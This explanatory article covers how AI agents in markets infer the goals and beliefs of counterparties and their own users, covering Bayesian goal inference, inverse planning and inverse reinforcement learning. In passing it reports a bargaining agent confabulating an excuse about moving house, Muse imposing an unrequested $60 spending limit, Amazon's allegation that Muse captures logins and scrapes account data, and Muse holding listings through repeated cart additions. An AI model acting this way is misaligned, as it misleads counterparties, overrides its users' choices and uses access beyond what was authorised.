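# How agents in markets infer intentions from behaviour, and when they misread the people they act for

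## Who infers what about whom in a market of agents

Software agents are programs that search, negotiate and pay on behalf of a person or a firm. Most recent ones run on large language models, systems that can take an instruction in ordinary language and carry it out with tools such as a web browser or a payment card. An agent has to use the other party's offers and messages to estimate what that party wants, and its own user's instructions, which never cover every case, to estimate what the user wants. Errors in either estimate can cause losses for the people involved.

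In economics, an agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a handbook chapter on AI agents in markets by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, applies the word to anyone who deploys an agent. A shopper with an assistant is therefore a principal, and so is the shop whose service agent answers that assistant. The counterparty is the agent on the other side of a trade, together with its principal.

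### A refused offer

The owner of a used bicycle won't sell it for less than $140, and a buyer will pay up to $180 for it. These limits are their reservation prices. Each person has an agent to do the haggling, and neither agent can see the other side's limit. Any price between $140 and $180 leaves both people better off, so the agents are bargaining over how to divide $40. The seller's agent lists the bicycle at $200. The buyer's agent offers $150, and the seller's agent refuses.

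How the buyer's agent should interpret that depends on goals, beliefs and intentions. A goal is an outcome that an actor's choices serve, such as a high price or a quick sale. A belief is something the actor takes to be true, such as that another buyer is about to call. An intention joins a goal to a plan the actor has settled on, such as holding out until Friday and then taking the best offer. The plan has to be settled because a person can want a bicycle and half expect to get one without having decided anything. For software, all three words are shorthand for whatever in the program governs its choices.

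Write *r* for the seller's reservation price and *w* for the price her agent expects to get by waiting, less the trouble of waiting. If price is all that matters, the agent refuses an offer *p* whenever *p* < max(*r*, *w*). From a refusal at $150 the buyer's agent therefore learns that at least one of the two numbers is above $150, and it does not learn which. The first number belongs to the seller's goal and the second to her agent's belief about the market. Once collection dates and other terms come in, the possibilities multiply. The buyer's agent does not know that the floor is $140, so all of these are open to it:

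| What the seller wants | What her agent believes | What would get the buyer his bicycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least $160 | No other buyer is in sight | An offer of $160 |
| At least $140 | Another buyer will pay $175 | An offer above $175, or patience if that buyer may drop out |
| At least $140 | This buyer will go higher after one refusal | The same $150 again, held firmly |
| At least $140, and the bicycle gone by Sunday | This buyer cannot collect before Tuesday | $150 with collection on Saturday |

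Each of the four rows calls for a different reply to the same refusal. To choose among them, the buyer's agent needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how goals and beliefs produce actions. The rows leave out a fifth possibility, that the seller told her agent she hoped for "around $200" and the agent mistook this for a minimum. In that case, the refusal serves none of her wishes.

### Three inferences and their evidence

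Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a real sale much like this one. In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy. One Claude agent per person then traded in the company's chat system for a week, with no human input once trading began. In the run that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent asked $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair, another countered with $55, and they agreed on $65.

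An agent bargaining with another agent first has to predict what the other will do next, using its bids, its messages, and the time between them. How informative these are depends on how the market is set up. Anthropic's marketplace gave agents their turns at random, so a slow reply there didn't indicate reluctance. Tone was also unreliable. The agent that wanted the folding bike pleaded and wept because its principal had asked it to act like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. It also announced that it had up to $100 to spend, which was just the budget everyone had.

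Mistakes about the other agent cost money in two ways. If the buyer's agent pays $175 when the seller would have accepted $155, its principal loses $20 and the seller gains it. If the agent insists on a price the other side will not accept, the sale falls through and the buyer and seller together forgo $40.

Inferences about the person behind the other agent are even less direct. The buyer's side sees signs of the seller's $140 floor only through her agent, and the agent's own traits, including its skill, affect those signs. Anthropic ran its market four times in parallel with the same people and goods. In two of the runs, each participant had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent selling and $38 with a Haiku agent selling. Anyone who took the $38 to show how little the owner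 valued the bike would have mistaken the model's effect on the price for the owner's preference. One pair of sales could be chance, but across the 161 items that sold at least twice, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, against a median price of $12.

The principals' wishes showed mainly in the asking price. Sellers who had requested aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic controlled for asking price, the effect of the aggressive instruction was no longer statistically significant.

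Agents also make things up. One excused a late reply with a story about moving into a new place. Anthropic found confabulated details in that exchange and suspected that the model was playing a human online. A counterparty that used such a message to draw conclusions about the agent's owner could build a profile of someone who does not exist.

Sometimes the principal wants the agent's behaviour to differ from her own. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, recall the economist Thomas Schelling's insight that a bargainer can gain by delegating to someone with different incentives, usually someone less desperate to agree. A principal who uses a software agent can, in theory, choose those incentives freely. Suppose the bicycle buyer, who would pay $180, tells his agent to stop at $150, while the seller, who would take $140, tells hers to hold at $170. Both agents follow their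 orders, and no sale takes place. This is the kind of waste Hadfield and Koh mean when they warn of a race to the bottom. An observer who took either agent's limit for its principal's real limit would be wrong.

When an agent misjudges the principal on the other side, the error can harm a person who had no part in the inference. If the seller's agent wrongly concludes that the buyer is rich or in a hurry, the buyer faces a higher price.

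An agent usually has more information about its own principal than about others in the market. It has instructions, and it may also have a record of past choices and access to personal files. In *Project Deal*, each agent had only an interview of less than ten minutes and could not ask further questions. One agent bought a man the exact snowboard he already owned. It had inferred his taste correctly but lacked the information that he no longer needed a snowboard.

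An agent can still infer a lot from a short instruction. A September 2025 draft of a handbook chapter by Shahidi and colleagues reports a study with workers on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. One worker wrote that they liked games and puzzles, wanted at least $10 an hour and never recorded audio. A language model could use this to rank the available tasks, and could reasonably guess that the worker would not want to record video either, though the instruction did not mention it.

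When an agent guesses badly, its own principal usually bears the loss and may never find out. Anthropic's survey suggests that people notice little. Twenty-eight participants had a Haiku agent in one mixed run and an Opus agent in the other, and 11 of them preferred the Haiku agent's results. On a seven-point fairness scale with 4 as the midpoint, the two models' deals scored 4.06 and 4.05. The participants were volunteers from one company, and the problem was poor bargaining more than misread wishes, but a principal who sees only the finished deal has little chance of spotting either.

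Contracts partly determine who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. According to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox?*, Best Buy's terms make customers responsible for what their digital agents do, while American Express has introduced protection against eligible charges that result from an agent's error. Agents' mistakes can also hurt other people by distorting prices. Hadfield and Koh argue that in a large market, mistakes don't affect prices if they are independent and average out to zero. But if many agents favour the same marketplace, or a third party manipulates them, prices stop reflecting what people want. Agents that share one underlying model seem unlikely to make independent mistakes.

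### The principal-agent problem without a selfish agent

The principal-agent problem is economists' standard account of what goes wrong when one party acts for another. In it, as Shahidi and colleagues put it, the principal's preferences are already known, and the difficulty is to stop a self-interested agent from shirking. An estate agent, for example, has interests of his own, such as an easy week or a quick commission, and he knows things the homeowner who hired him cannot check, including how hard he tried and whether a better buyer was about to appear. The owner therefore ties the agent's pay to something both can observe, such as the sale price. This remedy is imperfect, because pay by results exposes the agent to bad luck, while a flat fee gives him little reason to work hard.

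Hadfield and Koh observe that most people dislike work, whereas a designer can at least in principle give a software agent a reward function (the score that its training pushes it to raise) under which it does not shirk. Even such an agent can fail its principal, because nobody can say in advance what they would choose in every situation, just as no contract provides for every contingency. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In one, the principal cannot fully state a preference, as when a buyer cannot say what makes a bicycle comfortable. In the other, the agent misinterprets what the principal did state, as when the seller's agent took "around $200" for a minimum. Paying the agent by results fixes neither, because it is already trying to do what the principal wants.

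Buyers are worse placed than sellers because their agents need to know more about what they want. The chapter's example is housing, where a seller mostly trades price against speed while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things. The same asymmetry holds for a bicycle, though it is a simpler purchase. The seller's agent can do well with a floor price and a deadline, while the buyer's agent needs to know about frame size, hills, rust and whether a child seat has to fit. The September draft made the plausible forecast that better models would reduce the failures caused by the agent's misunderstanding but not those caused by the principal.

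An agent with no interests of its own is also an idealisation. Hadfield and Koh stress that developers cannot be sure what their systems are optimising. The agent's owner has interests too. Walmart's assistant Sparky and Amazon's Alexa for Shopping already carry advertisements, as Digiday's *As AI shopping assistants multiply* reports, and the grocery service Instacart has begun to test sponsored products in its own assistant. When a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini, Sparky takes over the basket, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). The principal-agent problem returns with such assistants, because the company behind the software has divided loyalties.

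### How far agents trade in late 2026

Agents still handle only 0.4% of e-commerce transactions, according to an estimate by the consultancy Bain & Company cited in Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*. In the United States, one shopper in five now starts a search in an AI tool, but only about 8% have let an agent buy, the software company Salesforce told the broadcaster KTVU for *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*. In China, 39% of shoppers have bought through an agent, according to a different firm, Global Payments, cited in the Reuters report *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026).

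Reuters also tested an agent in November, Meta's Muse, which launched in September and has passed ten million downloads. It gave Muse $200 to buy presents for five fictional relatives. According to etailment's *Meta Muse* (2026), Muse failed at the checkout eleven times, bought five presents and got two of them delivered on time. Most of the trouble came from logins and blocked sites. When choosing athletic shoes, though, Muse set itself a $60 limit to protect the overall budget and then suggested only Skechers. It suggested Nike and Adidas after the testers had it raise the limit, although both brands sell plenty of shoes for less than $60.

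The advertising group Dentsu saw the same narrowness when it gave Muse and OpenAI's Dot a credit card around Black Friday. Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* reports that the two placed 22 orders for $1,845.64, and that Muse considered only one brand in eight of the ten tasks that named none. Visa ran a larger test of 22 models from 12 laboratories. About 43% of the runs failed, and in more than half of those failures the agent bought something that did not match the customer's stated requirements, according to NDTV Profit. More than a fifth of all runs therefore ended in a mismatched purchase. Bot blockers cannot explain these failures, because the purchases went through.

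A shop can refuse to deal with an agent even if the agent's principal has authorised it, and shops' policies differ widely. Walmart and Sephora admit selected agents, QVC lets them complete purchases, and Shopify has opened a catalogue of a billion listings to them. Gap and Coach let agents browse but not pay. United Airlines and Kohl's restrict or block them, and Target sometimes blocks them, partly by accident. Walmart's human-verification checks have also unintentionally stopped Muse, even though Walmart is a Muse partner, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*.

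Amazon blocks all outside agents. It says it blocked Muse because Muse appears to capture customers' login details and scrape account data. Meta declined to comment on these claims. Amazon is also suing the start-up Perplexity over its Comet browser, and Perplexity argues that users authorised the browser to act. An appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in August, but the dispute is still open.

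For a used bicycle, eBay matters more than any of these. Since 20 February 2026, its user agreement has barred agents from placing orders without human review unless eBay gives permission (Maruccia, *eBay bans AI agents from shopping, but hints at future approved bots*). Agents could still browse until the autumn, when Muse lost access to listings for at least some users. The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access* (2026) reports that eBay denies a blanket ban and is in talks with possible partners. An item in a shopping cart used to be fair evidence that somebody wanted to buy it, but journalists at The Verge found that Muse could hold a listing on The RealReal, which sells second-hand designer goods, by adding it to a cart again and again. The RealReal then changed its bot defences.

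## Inferring goals and beliefs from actions

An item in a shopping cart is evidence that somebody wants to buy it only if people who want the item put it there more often than people who don't. Agents that use carts to hold listings make the two groups harder to tell apart. In Bayesian goal inference, the observer makes this comparison by listing the goals the other party might have, estimating how probable the action would be under each, and shifting its belief towards the goals under which the action is more probable.

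### A choice between two offers

Suppose the seller's agent offers the bicycle for $150 if the buyer collects it in seven days, or for $170 with delivery tomorrow. The buyer's agent takes the $150 offer. The seller also has a child seat to sell, and knowing whether this buyer cares more about price or speed would help her agent propose terms for it.

The seller's agent starts with a list of candidate goals and a prior probability for each, meaning its estimate before it sees the choice. Here the candidates are "cheap" and "fast", at 0.5 each. Next it needs a choice model. If it assumed that buyers always take the offer that suits them best, one choice would settle the matter, and one slip by the buyer would settle it wrongly. Most of the literature assumes something more forgiving, the softmax or Boltzmann rule. The probability of an action rises with its utility, a number for how well the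 action serves the goal:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × utility of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × utility) over all available actions

Let the offer that suits the buyer's goal have a utility of 3 and the other offer a utility of 1. With β = 1, a buyer who wants "cheap" takes the $150 with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), which is 0.88. A buyer who wants "fast" takes it with probability 0.12. Bayes' rule then multiplies each goal's prior by the probability of the action under that goal, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

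P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

Since the priors are even, the probability of "cheap" is 0.88. If the seller's agent had given "cheap" a prior of 0.2, say because most of her earlier buyers were in a hurry, the same choice would have raised the probability only to 0.65.

The parameter β sets how closely choices follow utility. At β = 0 the buyer chooses at random, so his choice carries no information. As β grows, he takes the better offer more reliably, until a single choice nearly proves what he prefers. At β = 0.5, choosing the cheap offer gives the hypothesis "cheap" a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.88. With two offers, only β times the gap in utility affects the result, so a careful buyer with a mild preference can behave exactly like a careless buyer with a strong one. The seller's agent has to estimate β from other evidence, such as the behaviour of other buyers, or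 include several values of β in its hypotheses.

An agent accounts for each later choice by multiplying in its likelihood. After a second cheap choice at β = 1, the probability of "cheap" reaches 0.98, if the buyer makes each choice independently. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), a paper on animated characters, describes a program that keeps a probability for each hypothesis and updates it after every move.

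### Inverse planning

Many actions matter only for what they lead to. A counter-offer is worth making because of the deal that may follow, so its utility depends on a plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, built this into the choice model by defining the utility of a move as the negative of the expected cost of reaching the goal after making it. They computed what a sensible planner would do under each goal, added softmax noise, and then used Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the moves.

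In a test of this idea, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze with a wall and three marked goals, A, B and C. Each of 99 animations paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. While the dot was on a path that was the shortest way to both A and B, they rated those two goals about equally likely. One step past the wall toward A or B was enough to resolve their doubt. When the wall had a gap and the dot went around it anyway, viewers gave B a much lower rating early on, since a dot heading for B could have gone through the gap. The dot took the same path as in the maze without a gap, so the lower rating came from the shortcut it didn't use. Similarly, a seller who offers free delivery learns something when a buyer's agent ignores the offer, which she could not have learned without making it.

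Baker and colleagues compared several assumptions about goals. In the simplest, the dot has one goal throughout, so any detour counts as noise. Another lets the goal change, a third allows intermediate stops, and a crude rule of thumb uses only the latest move. The version with changing goals fitted the viewers' ratings best in this experiment, with β at 2.0 and a 25% chance of a change of goal after each move. The comparison shows that purposeful behaviour looks like carelessness when the list of possible goals is too short. A seller's agent that considers only price will conclude that a buyer who pays $20 for delivery is bad at arithmetic. Goals can also change in a market. A seller who held out all week may want the bicycle gone by Friday, which makes her refusal on Monday poor evidence of what she wants by then.

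The ratings came from people, so the experiment measured whether the model agrees with human observers. It did not measure whether either is right about the dot's real goals, because an animated dot has no goals.

Softmax noise also makes serious mistakes rare and spreads the rest evenly, with no tendency in any direction. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses the softmax rule but notes that it covers only non-systematic departures from the best action. An agent that always takes the first acceptable listing departs systematically, as does one that plans two steps ahead and then gets stuck. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models limited planning with an agent that makes a partial plan, acts on it and plans again. Its algorithm tracks possible goals and the partial plans that might be behind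 each, and extends those plans as it observes new actions. It did better than Bayesian methods that lack such a planning model, and it inferred goals accurately even from attempts that failed or backtracked. Unfinished attempts were also informative in the Reuters test, where a shop that counted only finished orders would have missed much of what Muse had come to buy.

### What the buyer knew

The calculation for the bicycle assumed that the buyer saw both offers. Suppose there is a 40% chance that he never saw the delivery offer, perhaps because his agent passed on only the first line of the message. A buyer who saw only the other offer would take it regardless of his goal. The seller's agent now has four hypotheses, each combining a goal with whether the buyer saw the delivery offer.

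| Buyer's goal | Saw the delivery offer? | Probability before the choice | Chance that he takes the $150 | Probability after the choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap | Yes | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.377 |
| Cheap | No | 0.20 | 1 | 0.286 |
| Fast | Yes | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.051 |
| Fast | No | 0.20 | 1 | 0.286 |

The two rows for "cheap" add up to 0.66, down from 0.88. The same choice also raises the probability that he missed the delivery offer from 0.40 to 0.57. Different combinations of goals and beliefs can explain the same action, so an observer who considers only goals or only beliefs will be too sure of what they infer.

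More observations don't necessarily help, because the buyer's agent may filter out the delivery offer every time. The probability of "cheap" is 0.68 after two cheap choices but falls to 0.59 after ten in a row, because a price-minded buyer who saw both offers would still take delivery about one time in eight. If he never does, the more likely explanation is that he doesn't know about it. A single purchase with delivery would rule that out, and so would one sale in which the seller's agent made sure that both offers reached him. Dentsu noticed that Muse tends to consider a single brand, which suggests that this problem could matter in practice. A shoe company could mistake the resulting purchases for loyalty when Muse had simply not considered other brands.

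*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known experiments on this kind of joint inference. People watched animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. There are three trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, and at most two come on any day. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot from his office. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. The 16 viewers judged that he liked Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least. They also judged that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck never appears in the animation.

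To reproduce this, Baker and colleagues gave their model of the student four parts: what he can see from where he stands, how he updates his beliefs from what he sees, how he plans given those beliefs and his tastes, and a prior over everything the observer doesn't know. In symbols, with *A* for the action, *D* for desires, *P* for what he perceives, *S* for the situation, and *B₀* and *B₁* for his beliefs before and after looking, the observer computes

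P(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | P, B₀) × P(P | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

The first factor on the right is the softmax choice from before, except that the student now acts on the world as he believes it to be. The group had set out an earlier version of the model in Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011). The 2017 study compared the full model with three others: one in which the student always knows the truth, one in which walking carries no penalty, and one that maps his movements directly onto ratings with no reasoning about minds. The full model matched viewers' ratings closely across many scenes. The model in which he always knows the truth cannot account for his walk around the building, because nobody who knew that the Mexican truck was absent would have gone to look.

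In a second experiment, viewers had to work out from somebody's movements which of six arrangements of food carts was the real one. This meant using another person's beliefs to infer facts about the world, which agents can also do in trade. If a rival buyer inspects the bicycle closely and then leaves without an offer, an agent that has seen only the photographs should raise its estimate of the chance that the frame is damaged.

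What an observer infers from an action depends on what else the observer thinks the agent could have done. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) gives the example of two people who share one burrito at a food truck. Tests of inverse planning usually supply the list of alternatives. In this work, one language model proposes the alternatives, another evaluates them, and a third converts the descriptions into the quantities the cognitive model needs: desire, risk and physical effort. When a shopping agent uses a site with thousands of listings, the seller knows what was on offer but seldom knows which listings the agent compared.

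### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse planning usually selects among a handful of named goals, while inverse reinforcement learning estimates a whole reward function, usually from many actions. A reward function gives a number to every situation the observed party could be in. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour, and began by describing every reward function that would make the behaviour optimal.

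The condition is simple to derive, and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at Seoul National University, sets out the steps. An action is optimal if no other action leads to more reward in total, now and later. The reward for being in the present situation is the same whichever action comes next, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is that the action must lead, on average, to situations at least as valuable as those any alternative leads to. Let *P₁* hold the transition probabilities under the observed actions and *Pₐ* those under an alternative, let *R* be the rewards, and let γ be the discount factor, which marks down later rewards. Then the behaviour is optimal exactly when

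(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative *a*

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this, because somebody who is indifferent to everything cannot make a mistake. Doubling every reward also doesn't change which choices are best. Even without these cases, many different rewards fit the same choice, as the bicycle example shows. Suppose the buyer weighs dollars against days. If he chooses a bicycle in seven days for $150 over one tomorrow for $170, avoiding the extra six days' wait is worth less than $20 to him, or under $3.33 a day. Every value from zero to $3.33 fits his choice equally well.

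To get a single answer, researchers add another criterion. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, lists the maximum-margin approach, which chooses the reward under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. The maximum-entropy method of Brian Ziebart and colleagues (2008) starts from averages, such as the average price a buyer pays and the average wait he accepts. Of the many patterns of behaviour that would produce those averages, it picks the one that adds the fewest assumptions. That pattern is a softmax over whole sequences of actions, where the probability of a sequence is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Unlike the optimality condition, this method can therefore learn from an imperfect buyer.

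Researchers now fit the same kind of model to software. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimates how a language model values the situations it can move to. It treats the value of each situation as a weighted sum of the model's internal activations for that situation, and finds the weights that make the model's actual moves most probable under a softmax. It fits separate weights to activations from before and after the model has written out its reasoning. An agent's developer could use this method, but a counterparty in a market could not, because it sees the agent's offers but not its activations.

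Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the inference is used for. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, by the expert's own standard, without learning what that standard is. Similarly, a seller's agent can use any of the values that fit this buyer's behaviour to predict how he will choose between $150 in a week and $170 tomorrow, but those values give different answers about whether he would pay $10 for delivery.

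### Language models that propose the hypotheses

All these methods need someone to list the possible goals in advance, which is feasible for three food trucks but not for an open market. Language models can suggest candidate goals in ordinary words, but scoring those candidates is then the difficult part.

*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that plays games against others whose strategies it doesn't know, and scores each hypothesis about a strategy by how well it predicts the opponent's moves. GPT-4 suggests a strategy from the history of play, such as "always plays rock", and predicts the opponent's next move under each of the five best suggestions so far. A correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1, and the hypothesis's score moves 30% of the way towards that result. The agent accepts a hypothesis once its score reaches 0.7. Starting from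 zero, this takes four correct predictions in a row, and a single miss then lowers the score to about 0.23. Unlike Bayes' rule as used above, this scheme gives older results less weight, so it can follow an opponent who changes strategy.

In a spatial version of rock, paper, scissors, the agent beat every comparison method in all nine scenarios, and its winnings rose sharply around the time a hypothesis passed the threshold. It did worse when Cross and colleagues removed the scoring, since GPT-4 could sometimes find the right hypothesis by reasoning alone, but not reliably. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats, a conventional reinforcement learner earned more overall than the agent. Cross and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4's clumsy movement around the map. In bargaining, the bigger obstacle is that there are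 so few rounds. The folding bike in Anthropic's market sold after one counter-offer and a compromise, before an agent could have made four correct predictions in a row.

*Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) adapts this architecture to the ordinary game of rock, paper, scissors, against opponents that follow simple rules. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses a similar comparison to infer goals. A robot and a person build something together, but the robot doesn't know what the person's design looks like from the other side. For each possible design, a language model writes what the person would plausibly do, then rates how well that matches what the person did.

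*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the food-truck model. A language model proposes a few values for each unknown, such as the person's goal or belief, and estimates each conditional probability that Bayes' rule requires. The program does the arithmetic and also selects which unknowns to include. In one test story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them out of her sight, and she starts arranging an anniversary bouquet. When the program considers only the state of the roses and what she might have seen, it puts the probability that she believes they are fresh at 0.50. It then adds her action and her goal, which show that she believes they are fresh, since she would not make the bouquet from roses she believed ruined.

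The program scored 80.9% across five sets of such questions, while GPT-4o, the model it uses, scored 63.4% when answering directly. With a model structure written by hand, the program scored 82.7%, so choosing the unknowns automatically lowered its score by only 1.8 points. Both language models in these comparisons are now old, and newer ones may need less help. The questions are also limited to short stories with one right answer.

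The rule for adding unknowns deserves some caution because it rewards certainty. It applies a small penalty for each extra variable, so the program adds one only if the answer becomes more certain. In the bicycle example, the model that ignores what the buyer saw gives 0.88 and the better model gives 0.66, so the rule would keep the worse one. Zhang and colleagues list a related weakness, that the program may fail to identify which mental variables matter. They also list poor probability estimates when several hypotheses resemble one another.

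Other recent systems differ mainly in where their probabilities come from. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), a language model revises written guesses about somebody's thoughts as events unfold and weights them by how well they explain each action, without an explicit model of rational choice. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) keeps the Bayesian structure and estimates how likely an action is with a model of up to 405 billion parameters, steered by small models trained on the task. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) drops goals. A language model writes short programs that could have produced the behaviour, Bayesian weighting selects the best ones, and the system runs them to predict what comes next. This suits a market where a seller's software may simply cut the price by $5 a day until Friday.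 The program would forecast Thursday's price correctly, but it wouldn't show what the seller would accept on Wednesday.

Scores from a language model are not automatically probabilities. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) includes sample outputs from a task of guessing which arrangement of blocks somebody is building. In one, the model sensibly treated all the goals as equally likely after a single uninformative move. In another, it tried to narrow the field but selected every hypothesis. For *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026), researchers asked the model to predict actions from beliefs and desires, inverted those predictions by Bayes' rule, and compared the result with what the model inferred when asked directly. A more lenient version of this check tests only whether a belief the model infers from an action would, when fed back in, lead it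 to predict that action. An agent's developer could run the same check on a newer model before relying on it to infer counterparties' intentions.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Economists and computer scientists call a quantity unidentifiable when different values of it predict exactly the same data. The buyer's value for a day's wait was one example. Joar Skalse and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity each kind of data leaves. Some of the ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't affect choices. For example, if a reward function adds reward when a negotiator gets closer to a deal and subtracts the same amount when it moves away, these changes cancel along the route and the negotiator's choices stay the same. Data from noisy choosers rule out more reward functions than data from perfect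 ones do, because the frequency of a mistake indicates how much reward it loses. Reward functions that lead to the same choices in one environment can still lead to different choices in another.

The seller's agent can learn more by varying its offers, for example by offering delivery for $160 next time. If the buyer still prefers to wait and pay $150, avoiding a day's wait is worth less than $1.67 to him. If he takes the delivery, it is worth between $1.67 and $3.33. A few more offers would narrow the range. This is the same principle as the gap in the maze wall, and it works well as long as the agent's model of how the buyer chooses is right.

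*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2018) raised a problem that observing responses to new offers cannot solve. It treats behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, the process that turns what somebody wants into what they do. The buyer who keeps taking the cheap offer may want to save money and be good at it, may want to spend as much as possible but reliably do the opposite, or may want nothing and simply have the habit. With the right planner, each account reproduces everything he does in every environment. Under the softmax rule, the first two accounts give the same choice probabilities, because reversing the sign of both β and the utilities leaves every probability unchanged.

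Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the observer cannot rule out the second and third accounts, contrived as they seem, by preferring the simplest one. Measured by the length of the shortest program that describes them, such degenerate accounts are about as simple as any that fit, and the reasonable one may well be more complicated, since real people have many biases. The observer therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, which it cannot infer from behaviour. Examples are that people do not systematically act against their own goals, and that regret after a purchase is a sign of a mistake.

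This seems to be a bigger problem for the theory of inference than for its practice. People make much the same assumptions about each other, and the agreement between viewers and the food-truck model suggests that approximate rationality is one of them. That agreement doesn't prove the assumptions are correct, and they matter most where they are least certain. For example, someone who buys on impulse late every night either enjoys it or wishes he could stop, and his receipts look the same in both cases. If a principal knows that her agent is learning from her, she can choose actions that teach it what she wants, an arrangement researchers call an assistance game.

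Even an observer with good assumptions will get details of the choice model wrong, and some errors matter more than others. In the bicycle example, a wrong β changed the confidence from 0.88 to 0.73 but left the same goal most likely. Overlooking a bias is worse, because more data can then make the observer more certain of the wrong goal. Suppose the buyer wants speed, but seven times in ten his agent takes the first offer on the list without comparing, and the seller's agent always lists the $150 offer first. In 20 sales, the buyer's agent will take the cheap offer about 15 times. An observer who uses the softmax rule at β = 1 and ignores the order of the list would then put the odds at nearly 500 million to one in favour of a low price being the buyer's goal.

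Small errors in the choice model can also distort the inferred preferences. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, the inferred utility gap between two options is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. If somebody takes a bad offer once in a thousand times, the gap is 6.9, and if once in a million, it is 13.8. The inferred strength of preference doubles, although the two patterns differ in only about one choice per thousand. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded more generally that very mild errors in the choice model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

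Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan (2023), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful result. They too could construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but these biases were designed to do the most damage. Under conditions they considered reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, and their experiments with simulated and human data supported this. The two papers are compatible. Worst cases exist, but nobody has established whether the real buyers that shopping agents act for resemble them. If they don't, a better model of how a buyer chooses will give a better estimate of what he wants.

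Until an agent knows more about what a buyer wants, it can limit the harm of a wrong guess by keeping several hypotheses. Ramachandran and Amir developed the Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning, which returns a probability distribution over reward functions, whereas earlier methods return a single function. A seller's agent that assigns probability 0.66 to the buyer wanting a child seat cheap and 0.34 to wanting it fast can offer both sets of terms, but one that rounds 0.66 up to certainty will offer only the cheaper terms. The distribution can also include different models of how the buyer chooses, such as reading the whole list or taking the top item. This does not help if the true hypothesis is not among those considered, and when hypotheses predict identical behaviour, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior.

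### When several agents respond to one another

So far the buyer has faced fixed offers. When there are several agents, the best action for each depends on what the others do, so an observer cannot judge how likely an action is under a given goal without some idea of what the actor expected the others to do.

Suppose a second seller lists an identical bicycle and also has a floor of $140. Each seller asks either $170 or $150 without seeing the other's price, and the buyer takes the cheaper bicycle, or tosses a coin if the prices are equal. Each seller makes more on average by matching the other's price. If the other asks $170, a seller who also asks $170 has an even chance of gaining $30, or $15 on average, while asking $150 gains her a certain $10. If the other asks $150, she gains $5 on average by asking $150 and nothing by asking $170.

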